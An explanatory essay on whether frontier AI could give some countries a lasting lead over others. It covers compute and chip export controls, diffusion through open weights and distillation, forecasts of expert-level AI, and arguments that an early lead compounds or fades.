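# Could Frontier AI Give Some Countries a Lasting Lead Over Others?

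## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. These models do a growing share of the mental work that employers used to pay people for, such as research, programming, planning and analysis, a shift called cognitive automation. If it reaches expert level in many fields at once, it may upset the balance between countries, because software that does an expert's work can be copied. The first country to reach that level could gain the equivalent of millions of experts within months, while universities would need decades to train that many.

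Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gave the claim its best-known wording in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Each genius would be a copy of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work through a computer for days or weeks at a stretch, as a remote employee would. The chips used to train the model could then run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking per hour as ten million people.

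Amodei does not expect all that thinking to lead directly to results. Cells in a dish grow at their own pace, physicists lack data that only a bigger accelerator could produce, and the law sets requirements for clinical trials. Countries differ in how many laboratories, factories and records they have for the copies to work with, so the same million copies would help some countries more than others.

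Many writers call AI at about this level artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Amodei dislikes the term and sets a higher standard, requiring AI to be better than the best humans.

### What it means to be ahead

Several steps separate having the best AI model from staying ahead of other countries, and any of them can fail. Suppose a company in one country releases the world's best model for designing batteries. At that point the country has only a model lead. If its battery makers ignore the model while a rival country's factories all use a slightly worse one, the rival leads in deployment, which means putting AI to productive use across an economy or a state. Deployment may then raise national capability, which is what a country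 can produce, discover, hack or defend. Even a large lead in capability may be gone in five years, so the claim that a country has a lasting advantage needs a separate argument.

States have often failed to turn new technology into power. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) defines power as a state's relative capability to achieve what it wants in international affairs, and it recalls how badly institutions can handle a new tool. The US Air Force preferred bombers and adopted intercontinental missiles only under direct pressure from President Eisenhower. Many European armies never copied Napoleon's mass conscription, though it had beaten them, because it threatened their officers' hierarchy. Size can also be a misleading guide to power. Japan in 1938 had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, but it still built a navy that could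 challenge the American one.

### Lag and capability gap

When people say that one country is "a year ahead" in AI, they are describing a lag, the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. A capability gap is how much more one country can do than another at a given moment. The lag can shrink while the capability gap grows, or the reverse.

If two sisters are born exactly a year apart and grow along the same curve, the younger reaches each height twelve months after the elder. That lag stays constant, but the gap between their heights changes a great deal. The elder may be 25 centimetres taller on the day the younger is born, perhaps six centimetres taller when they are eight and nine, and no taller when they are twenty and twenty-one.

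Children slow down as they grow. AI may speed up, and then a constant lag means a widening gap. If a country's capability multiplies by *g* each year and its rival trails on the same path by *L* years, the leader can do *g^L* times as much. With yearly doubling, a lag of one year gives the leader a factor of 2. Cut the lag to six months but let capability grow tenfold a year, and the factor is about 3.2. The follower has halved its lag and is further behind. (The sum needs something countable, such as output. Scores on a test with a ceiling will not do.)

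The most dramatic statements about AI and war depend on this conversion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei imagines dividing 100 million geniuses among national tasks, with ten million each for military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes a more modest comparison in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness. He likens a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. About five centuries separate the swordsmen from the Marines, so Amodei's comparison assumes that AI can compress centuries of ordinary progress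 into three years, which he has yet to establish.

### Decisive advantages, strategic and economic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the strongest term in the debate, "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other assets sufficient for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". An actor either meets this threshold or doesn't, and the threshold depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

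The bar is very high. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, argues that being "merely much more powerful" than a rival is not enough, citing Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States outclassed its opponents but still failed. Iraq is an awkward example because the invasion did remove the government it targeted, but none of the three wars looks like domination with acceptable losses.

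Early discussion was about a single AI project racing ahead of the rest of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) sums up the usual reply, which is that other projects will always be only slightly less powerful and that coalitions will form against the front-runner. The problem is somewhat different for a country, which has an army, a tax base and allies but may have only loose control over the companies on its soil.

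The newer term "decisive economic advantage" comes from a paper of the same name from the American research organisation RAND (Sytsma, 2026). It describes a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings experience and income. The income buys more chips, which allow better AI and still wider use. The gap grows until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter, short of a large outside shock.

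Bostrom's term describes the size of a lead, while Sytsma's describes its direction and cause. A country barely ahead of its rival may already have a decisive economic advantage, while a country ten times richer than its rival has none if the ratio shrinks every year. Sytsma allows that world-dominating superiority could produce a decisive economic advantage, but such an advantage can also start small, and it does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

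The RAND report is less consistent about permanence. It calls falling behind "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold in its preface, but says in its conclusion that such outcomes are not permanent. The conclusion fits the formal definition better, because that definition allows for outside shocks.

Two more terms describe what makes a lead grow or shrink. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI software at an ever faster pace without needing more chips. This is the quickest way for a lead to compound. Diffusion, the spread of a technology or the knowledge behind it from the leader to others, shrinks leads. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that appeared to match American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and many observers took it as proof that diffusion was eroding the American lead. A shorter companion essay to the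 RAND report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues instead that such efficiency gains can close a gap between models while leaving large gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

### How companies make, run and copy models

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a company feeds the model data, and an algorithm makes an enormous number of small adjustments to the numbers, one after each error. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a digest of an international expert review, says the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, they increasingly look to this stage for improvements.

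Running a finished model means loading its weights onto chips and giving it work, and every working copy takes up chip time. A country with the weights of a brilliant model but only a thousand chips has a small office of geniuses. It would need millions of chips to have anything like Amodei's nation of them. Compute means the chips and the data centres that house them. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes it as the input for training, enhancing and deploying advanced models, which is why governments that want to slow a rival's AI target chips first.

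Chips are also unusually easy for governments to control. The American company Nvidia dominates AI chip design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips. Daniels and Chang found in 2021 that the United States and its allies held the key technical inputs for the most advanced AI chips. China has its own suppliers, Huawei and Cambricon. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in December 2025 that Huawei's chips performed worse than Nvidia's but were close to good enough for many users.

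An export control is a rule against selling a product abroad without a government licence. The US government imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the limits, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts. It has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a strong chip but not its best, and by the end of May 2026 his administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

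With Nvidia's H200 chip, the lag sounds worse than the gap. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. In Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the newer Blackwell chips, which China is still not allowed to buy, are about 1.5 times faster at training than the H200.

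Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports the same think tank's estimate that remote access to chips in other countries, especially Malaysia, supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. How much this reduces China's compute depends on enforcement, and smuggling remains a way round the rule.

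None of these rules stops a model from spreading once it exists. A developer may release an open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with R1, by publishing its weights. Anyone with suitable chips can then download and run it, and the developer cannot take it back. If the weights are kept secret, a rival can still try distillation, which means asking the stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This can take far less work than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Both routes shorten the lag between models, but they don't supply chips, so a follower may still lack the computing power to run many copies of the model it obtains.

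### Where the developers are, and where opinion divides

Only the United States and China have companies that build models at or near the frontier. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Other countries buy access, run open-weight models or do without. Some of them are middle powers, which are countries with an advanced economy and some leverage but no frontier developer of their own. South Korea is one, and its leverage comes from its semiconductor industry.

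There are four competing views about what happens next. The first is that an early lead compounds, because the leader can use its AI to build better AI and spend the proceeds on more compute than anyone behind it. The second is that leads in AI are short-lived, because knowledge leaks and followers can copy a discovery for less than the leader spent making it. The third is that the contest between the United States and China matters less than the gap between those two and everyone else, and that most countries fall behind together. The fourth is that rivals can block a decisive advantage, because states that see one coming have the means and motive to stop it.

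## Forecasts of expert-level AI labour and what AI does so far

How much the choice between these views matters depends on how soon AI can do expert work, and in how many fields at once. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of this century. The forecasters are not all predicting the same achievement, so a date is of little use unless we know what the forecaster expects to exist by then.

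### What the forecasters expect, and when

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts one of the least demanding milestones, which he calls "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would also develop scientific theories and compose symphonies. His test for minimal AGI is still strict. The system must pass every typical human task, and then teams of people with access to every detail of it must search for months without finding a weak spot. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that by late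 November he had raised this to 65 per cent, after a run of AI results in mathematics and physics.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, sets perhaps the highest bar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the definition Hassabis gave at Davos in January: a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, a new theory of physics or a new genre of art; proving an existing conjecture would not be enough. Hassabis has also proposed an Einstein Test, in which developers would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity.

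In January, Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. By late May he was saying 2030, give or take a year. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in October he said two to three years, or roughly 2028 or 2029. His estimate had moved three to seven years earlier in nine months. Marcus, a persistent critic of such forecasts, agrees with Hassabis's January estimate and expects no AGI this decade. Some of the shift may come from a change in the milestone, which in January included the physical intelligence of an athlete, while The Free Press Journal describes the October version only in terms of cognition. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the matter seriously.

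Anthropic's milestone is closer to Hassabis's than to Legg's. Besides Nobel-level ability, speed and millions of copies, Amodei's definition requires a model that can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. The model has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its copies can take on unrelated tasks or work together, perhaps with extra training for particular jobs. In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and said the system could be one or two years away, so his earliest date had slipped by about a year.

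In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic says it expects "transformative AI", a term it ties to the same country of geniuses, by 2028. The company wrote the paper to persuade Washington to tighten chip controls, and an early date helps that argument. Negele and colleagues warn about such incentives in their review of forecasts by company leaders, but add that these leaders see the next models before anyone else and were comparatively accurate about past jumps in ability.

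The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. For expert labour in general, their milestone is a "top-expert-dominating AI". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes their estimate of a 35 to 65 per cent chance that it arrives before 2028. He is more cautious, and gives even the superhuman researcher a somewhat under 50 per cent chance of arriving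 in 2027.

A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did most to change the group's mind. It estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI itself. Before the report, Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher was around 2030. The forecast moved by three years largely because of this report, and another could move it back. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so almost no outsiders can judge it.

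Negele and colleagues, who work mostly at RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, give a window of 2030 to 2040 for AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work. They allow a "non-trivial" chance that it arrives earlier and do not call it likely by any particular date. They compared existing forecasts and then asked whether developers would run short of data, chips or new algorithms. Training compute was growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, equivalent to a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Together, these trends increased what they call effective compute about fourteenfold a year (they round it to fifteen), and they found no single shortage that would clearly stop this growth. They reviewed material only up to November 2025, so they include no results from 2026.

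A panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on other predictions, expects expert-level AI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the most exact milestone. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

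The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. The median expert put a quarter of the probability before 2039, half before 2050 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the panel's forecast reaches 50 per cent only after 2050. But the same experts underestimated how fast AI was already improving. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

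The harder milestones do not consistently have the later forecast dates. Hassabis expects an AI comparable to Einstein by 2029, while the panel does not expect AI to match a professional in the top tenth of each occupation until about 2050. Differences in definition therefore explain less of the disagreement than they seem to, and much of it is about how fast AI will progress. The panel's milestone does require broader ability, since a system that could derive general relativity would still miss it if it performed poorly as an insurance adjuster.

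### Why breadth matters

An AI model that has learned both chemistry and tax law can switch between them as soon as someone gives it a different task, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Earlier technologies were harder to move between kinds of work. Power looms made cloth cheaper but did not help with bookkeeping. Electricity reached far more of the economy, but each industry had to buy its own motors and rearrange its own factories, and no one could use a cotton mill's motor to design drugs. People are more flexible than motors, but retraining a chemist as a tax lawyer still takes years.

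Expert-level AI would give a state a new kind of expert workforce, one that could change profession quickly. A government with a million copies of an AI working on medicines could move them all to finding vulnerabilities in a rival's software during a crisis and then move them back. A country that led in this technology would lead in many fields at once, whereas Britain's early lead in cotton spinning gave it no particular lead in chemistry.

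The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to place AI in 2040 on a scale of historical importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank with electricity, as the technology of a century, a 24 per cent chance that it would rank with agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. They therefore think AI is about as likely to outrank electricity as to equal it.

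The argument only holds in fields where AI is good. Most valuable work takes a chain of different skills, and if AI does nine of ten steps very quickly, the people doing the tenth determine how fast the whole job gets done. Amodei himself gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and would gain little from hiring more pilots.

Negele and colleagues suggest that AI might automate AI research first, then the desk-bound part of other sciences, then the rest of office work, and finally physical work. They argue that a Nobel-level AI scientist might be easier to build than a reliable AI office worker, because science could offer clearer signals of success to train on, while office work depends on knowledge that no one has written down. If that order holds, AI would affect a country's laboratories before its ministries.

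### From chips to workers: an example with invented numbers

Suppose that Country A has 7 million AI chips free to run finished models and Country B has 1 million. Each working copy of the model occupies ten chips and runs all year, which comes to 8,760 hours. A human expert works 1,800 hours a year, and the model is exactly as good as the expert. Then

*labour, in full-time experts = copies × speed × hours worked ÷ 1,800*

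At human speed, a copy replaces 4.9 experts because it works around the clock. At ten times human speed, the low end of the range Amodei expects, it replaces 49. To see how this affects the balance between the countries, suppose also that A has 10 million human experts and B, which has more people, has 20 million.

| | Country A | Country B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 700,000 | 100,000 | 7 |
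| AI labour at human speed | 3.4 million experts | 0.5 million experts | 7 |
| AI labour at ten times human speed | 34 million experts | 4.9 million experts | 7 |
| AI at human speed plus human experts | 13.4 million | 20.5 million | 0.7 |
| AI at ten times human speed plus human experts | 44 million | 25 million | 1.8 |

While AI runs at human speed, B still has more expert labour in total, despite A's sevenfold lead in chips. Once AI runs ten times faster, A is well ahead. If AI labour keeps growing and the number of human experts stays the same, the ratio of A's total expert labour to B's gradually approaches seven. A lead in compute can therefore seem unimportant for years and then start to matter quite quickly.

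The ratio in AI labour stays at seven because speed, hours and chips per copy are the same in both countries. In practice they would differ. If B's engineers got each copy to run on five chips, the ratio would halve to 3.5. It would also halve if A instead set aside half its chips to train the next model. A sevenfold difference is plausible. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

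The same gap can also be measured in time. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind calculates that effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade, according to the Russian-language article *Что будет после AGI* (2026), which summarises his essay. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute is only about ten months behind.

Counting workers this way overstates both countries' AI labour. Genewein expects losses as the number of agents grows, because coordination gets harder and errors spread from one agent to the next. Many problems also have to be solved in sequence, so a million extra copies would mostly be waiting for the result of the previous step. The calculation also assumes that the model is as good as an expert at whatever its owner wants done.

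### How good and how broad AI's expert work is

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis prepared with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check each step of an argument. Inc. Russia reports that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks, and that the main ones all succeeded.

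AI also proved results in theoretical computer science that autumn. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of practical reach. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) recounts OpenAI's proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, so in this case AI overturned the experts' guess.

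These results meet one condition in Amodei's definition, proving unsolved theorems, in the year he had named as the earliest possible. They do less to meet Hassabis's definition, which requires first-rate new conjectures, because the conjecture here came from Riemann.

The best sign of AI's breadth is its progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model scored 74.2 per cent with tools. That is a large gain in under two years, across more subjects than any one person has mastered. But each exam question has a known answer and comes with all the information needed to find it, and neither is usually true of tasks in a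 job.

The evidence on paid work is strongest for software. METR's three-hour tasks are the kind companies pay programmers to do, and Negele and colleagues report that the length of task a model could finish had been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic reports that in one month with access to Mythos Preview, the developers of the web browser Firefox fixed almost twenty times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic probably chose its best example for a policy paper, but this was real work on a real product, and an attacker could use the same skill to find the bugs first.

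Other office work is harder to judge. Negele and colleagues collected failures from 2025, when Claude could not reliably run a small vending machine business and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made odd mistakes while trying to sell T-shirts online. Those results should not be held against current models, but the causes of the failures may have persisted. In April 2026, according to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said that models still could not, among other things, learn continuously from experience, remember what matters over a long task or reason consistently. A model with those faults would struggle with most office work, even if it did well on tests.

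Much of this unevenness arises because some answers are easier to check than others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Physics has no equivalent automatic check. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, presented an 83-page paper with a new mathematical approach to quantising gravity. Physicists are still arguing about it, according to Inc. Russia, whereas Sutherland finished his technical checks of the Riemann proof within a week.

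Amodei makes a bold argument about biology, where researchers check ideas by experiment. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a small number of people make most of these discoveries. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, and he imagines AI as a virtual biologist that tells people in the laboratory which experiments to run.

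In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. The models dated from the middle of 2025 and would look weak today, and a trained biologist may get far more out of good advice than a beginner. Even so, the trial gives reason not to infer laboratory results from exam scores, because knowing how to do a laboratory task and being able to carry it out are separate skills.

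Working scientists do report a benefit. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. If they now do 40 hours' work in 33, their productivity has risen by about a fifth. That is a large gain from such a new tool, though it is based on their own estimates and is far less than tenfold.

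In the same survey, about 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in research is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. In the invented example, Country A's sevenfold lead in AI labour could give it seven times as many AI-generated hypotheses. But if both countries had the same number of laboratories, they would test about the same number of hypotheses, and A would gain only to the extent that it chose better ones to test.

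## The case that an early lead compounds

A shortage of laboratories limits what extra AI labour can do for biology. It limits AI research much less, because most experiments in AI run on chips. People who expect an early lead to grow start from this difference. Put together from its strongest advocates, their case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI speeds up AI research. Bostrom built his argument on this in 2014, and Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their own successors.
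2. Compute buys better models and also better algorithms. Anthropic argues that researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, so whoever has the most chips will also make the most discoveries.
3. A lead in models carries over to other technologies. Anthropic names semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, and Aschenbrenner puts most weight on weapons.
4. The leader can keep rivals from copying. Aschenbrenner thinks this is possible with far better security, and Kokotajlo thinks automated research will make it easier.
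5. So a lead of months becomes one of years. Anthropic puts the American lead over China at "at least several months" and thinks the United States could lock in 12 to 24 months.

The premises also feed one another, because AI that helps a country make better chips also improves the AI that comes after it.

### Whether a head start grows by itself

Bostrom's original argument relied mostly on speed. He compared how long an AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far the leading project was ahead of the next. If the AI takes weeks and the lead is months, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, a few months could be enough for the winner to deal with potential rivals and establish a "singleton", a single power that makes the world's most important decisions. In this version of the argument,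 rivals' ability to copy the leader hardly matters because they have no time to use it.

Many people doubted that AI would advance so suddenly. In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo assumed for the sake of argument that progress would instead resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects contributing. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world. He argued that several times in the past three centuries, a state with a thirty-year lead in technology could have defeated everyone else combined. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years, or even four months, should give as large an advantage as thirty years did then, and leads of that length are common in technology.

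(Sytsma cites this post twice, once for the view that diffusion makes decisive advantages implausible and once for the view that gradual progress could produce them. Kokotajlo describes the former view only to attack it.)

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. To use invented numbers, suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival picks up 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If research then speeds up tenfold everywhere, the rival picks up 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

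The lead needed for domination has also shrunk, from thirty years to three, but this doesn't help the leader. Thirty years at the old pace and three years at the new one both produce 3,000 ideas, so the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs, as it did before the acceleration.

To extend its lead, the leader has to find new ideas and keep them secret. Suppose the world now produces 1,000 new ideas a year. If the leader keeps 10 per cent of them secret and the rest reach everybody, it needs 27 years to go from 300 secret ideas to 3,000. If it keeps 30 per cent, it needs nine years. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He reaches this conclusion because in his model, unlike in this calculation, a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster.

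His correction weakens the case that a company could pull ahead more than the case that a country could. A single company makes a small share of the world's discoveries, while a country that is home to most of the frontier developers may account for a large share. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast of gradual progress Kokotajlo had taken as his starting point, said he "totally" agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily. He also expected this to take less time as progress accelerates.

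### What makes a lag grow

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top. This is a weak point in the compounding argument, because if AI speeds up AI research, it will do so for the follower too, once the follower has models as good as the leader's are now. A lag of months becomes one of years only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress.

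A shortage of chips could have that effect, which is why Anthropic gives compute so much weight. It argues in its paper, against the common view, that Chinese developers can't make up for scarce chips with cleverer algorithms, because they need chips to discover the algorithms. Anthropic also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers say the shortage is holding them back. Kokotajlo once tried to imagine Israel using a six-month lead in AI to outgrow the rest of the world, with 5 per cent of the world's compute while the United States had more than ten times that share. Partway through, he conceded that the example did not work, because the Americans had so much more compute that they would catch up quickly. He continued by assuming that the Americans would need six more months to reach superintelligence, which he called unlikely.

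Suppose the American lead was six months in May 2026, when Anthropic published its paper. For the lead to reach 12 months by May 2028, Chinese companies would have to take 24 months to make the progress that American companies made in 18. That seems quite possible if they have far fewer chips. For the lead to reach 24 months by then, which is Anthropic's upper figure, they would have to move at a quarter of the American pace, taking 24 months to make the progress that American companies made in six. Their models in May 2028 would then only match the American models of May 2026.

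Even the lower figure would be a large change. Negele and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows about fourteenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lag amounts to a nearly fourfold gap in effective compute, and a 12-month lag to a fourteenfold gap.

So far, the American lead does not seem to have compounded much. American companies have had more and better chips for years, and export controls have been in place since 2022, yet these companies are still only months ahead. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If that is right, these workarounds have offset Chinese companies' shortage of chips, and the case for compounding depends almost entirely on whether the United States can stop them. If chips instead matter less than Anthropic thinks, stopping the workarounds may not produce a 12-month lead.

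### Keeping rivals from copying

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner estimated that American algorithmic secrets could help China as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, while export controls were raising Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and some talked about them at parties. He predicted that without much better security, American AI companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026.

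The best-known advocate of racing China expected the American lead to disappear by default, but he thought the government could prevent this. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, and the state could vet and monitor them. Trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

His prediction about leaks is nearly impossible to check, since a successful spy doesn't announce it. Others are easier. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* quotes him calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and the summary of his essay published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Neither date has passed. (Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stands to profit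 if he is right, and possibly if enough investors merely think so.)

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts as of May 2026 and found that most of those about technology had held up. Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would reason at length before answering and that electricity would hold back American data centres. His political forecasts did much worse. The companies did not merge into a national project, Congress did not vote trillions of dollars, and the government loosened chip controls, which he had expected it to tighten. That is a problem for the compounding argument, because the fourth premise in his version depended on the political forecasts.

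Dubach also questions Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent, the Manhattan Project. A state needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb, and other states can track and withhold these materials. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that algorithms also spread through published papers and reverse engineering.

Kokotajlo argues that automating AI research will make it harder for rivals to copy the leader. He made the case in a debate with Tom Davidson, who has written about how one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Once AIs do the research, Kokotajlo says, the number of people who know the important secrets will fall towards zero. A rival cannot plant a human spy in a workforce of AIs, and a company can keep its AIs from leaking secrets far more easily than it could silence a whole industry. Ordinary leaks would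 also arrive too late. If the leader is advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, foreign engineers will need months to take a new product apart, and by then it will be obsolete.

Even if AIs did the research, the secrets would still exist in the model weights. A spy who copied the weights would get the entire research staff, rather than only what one recruited researcher knew. Automation might therefore make leaks rarer but far more damaging. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes this as the theft he fears most. If China stole an automated researcher on the eve of an intelligence explosion, he writes, "any lead the US had would vanish". He may exaggerate, since China would still need chips to run the stolen researchers. Kokotajlo expects the leader's AIs to be much better at stopping cyberattacks. They may be, but they would have to stop every attempt to steal the weights,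 including attempts made before they are very good at it.

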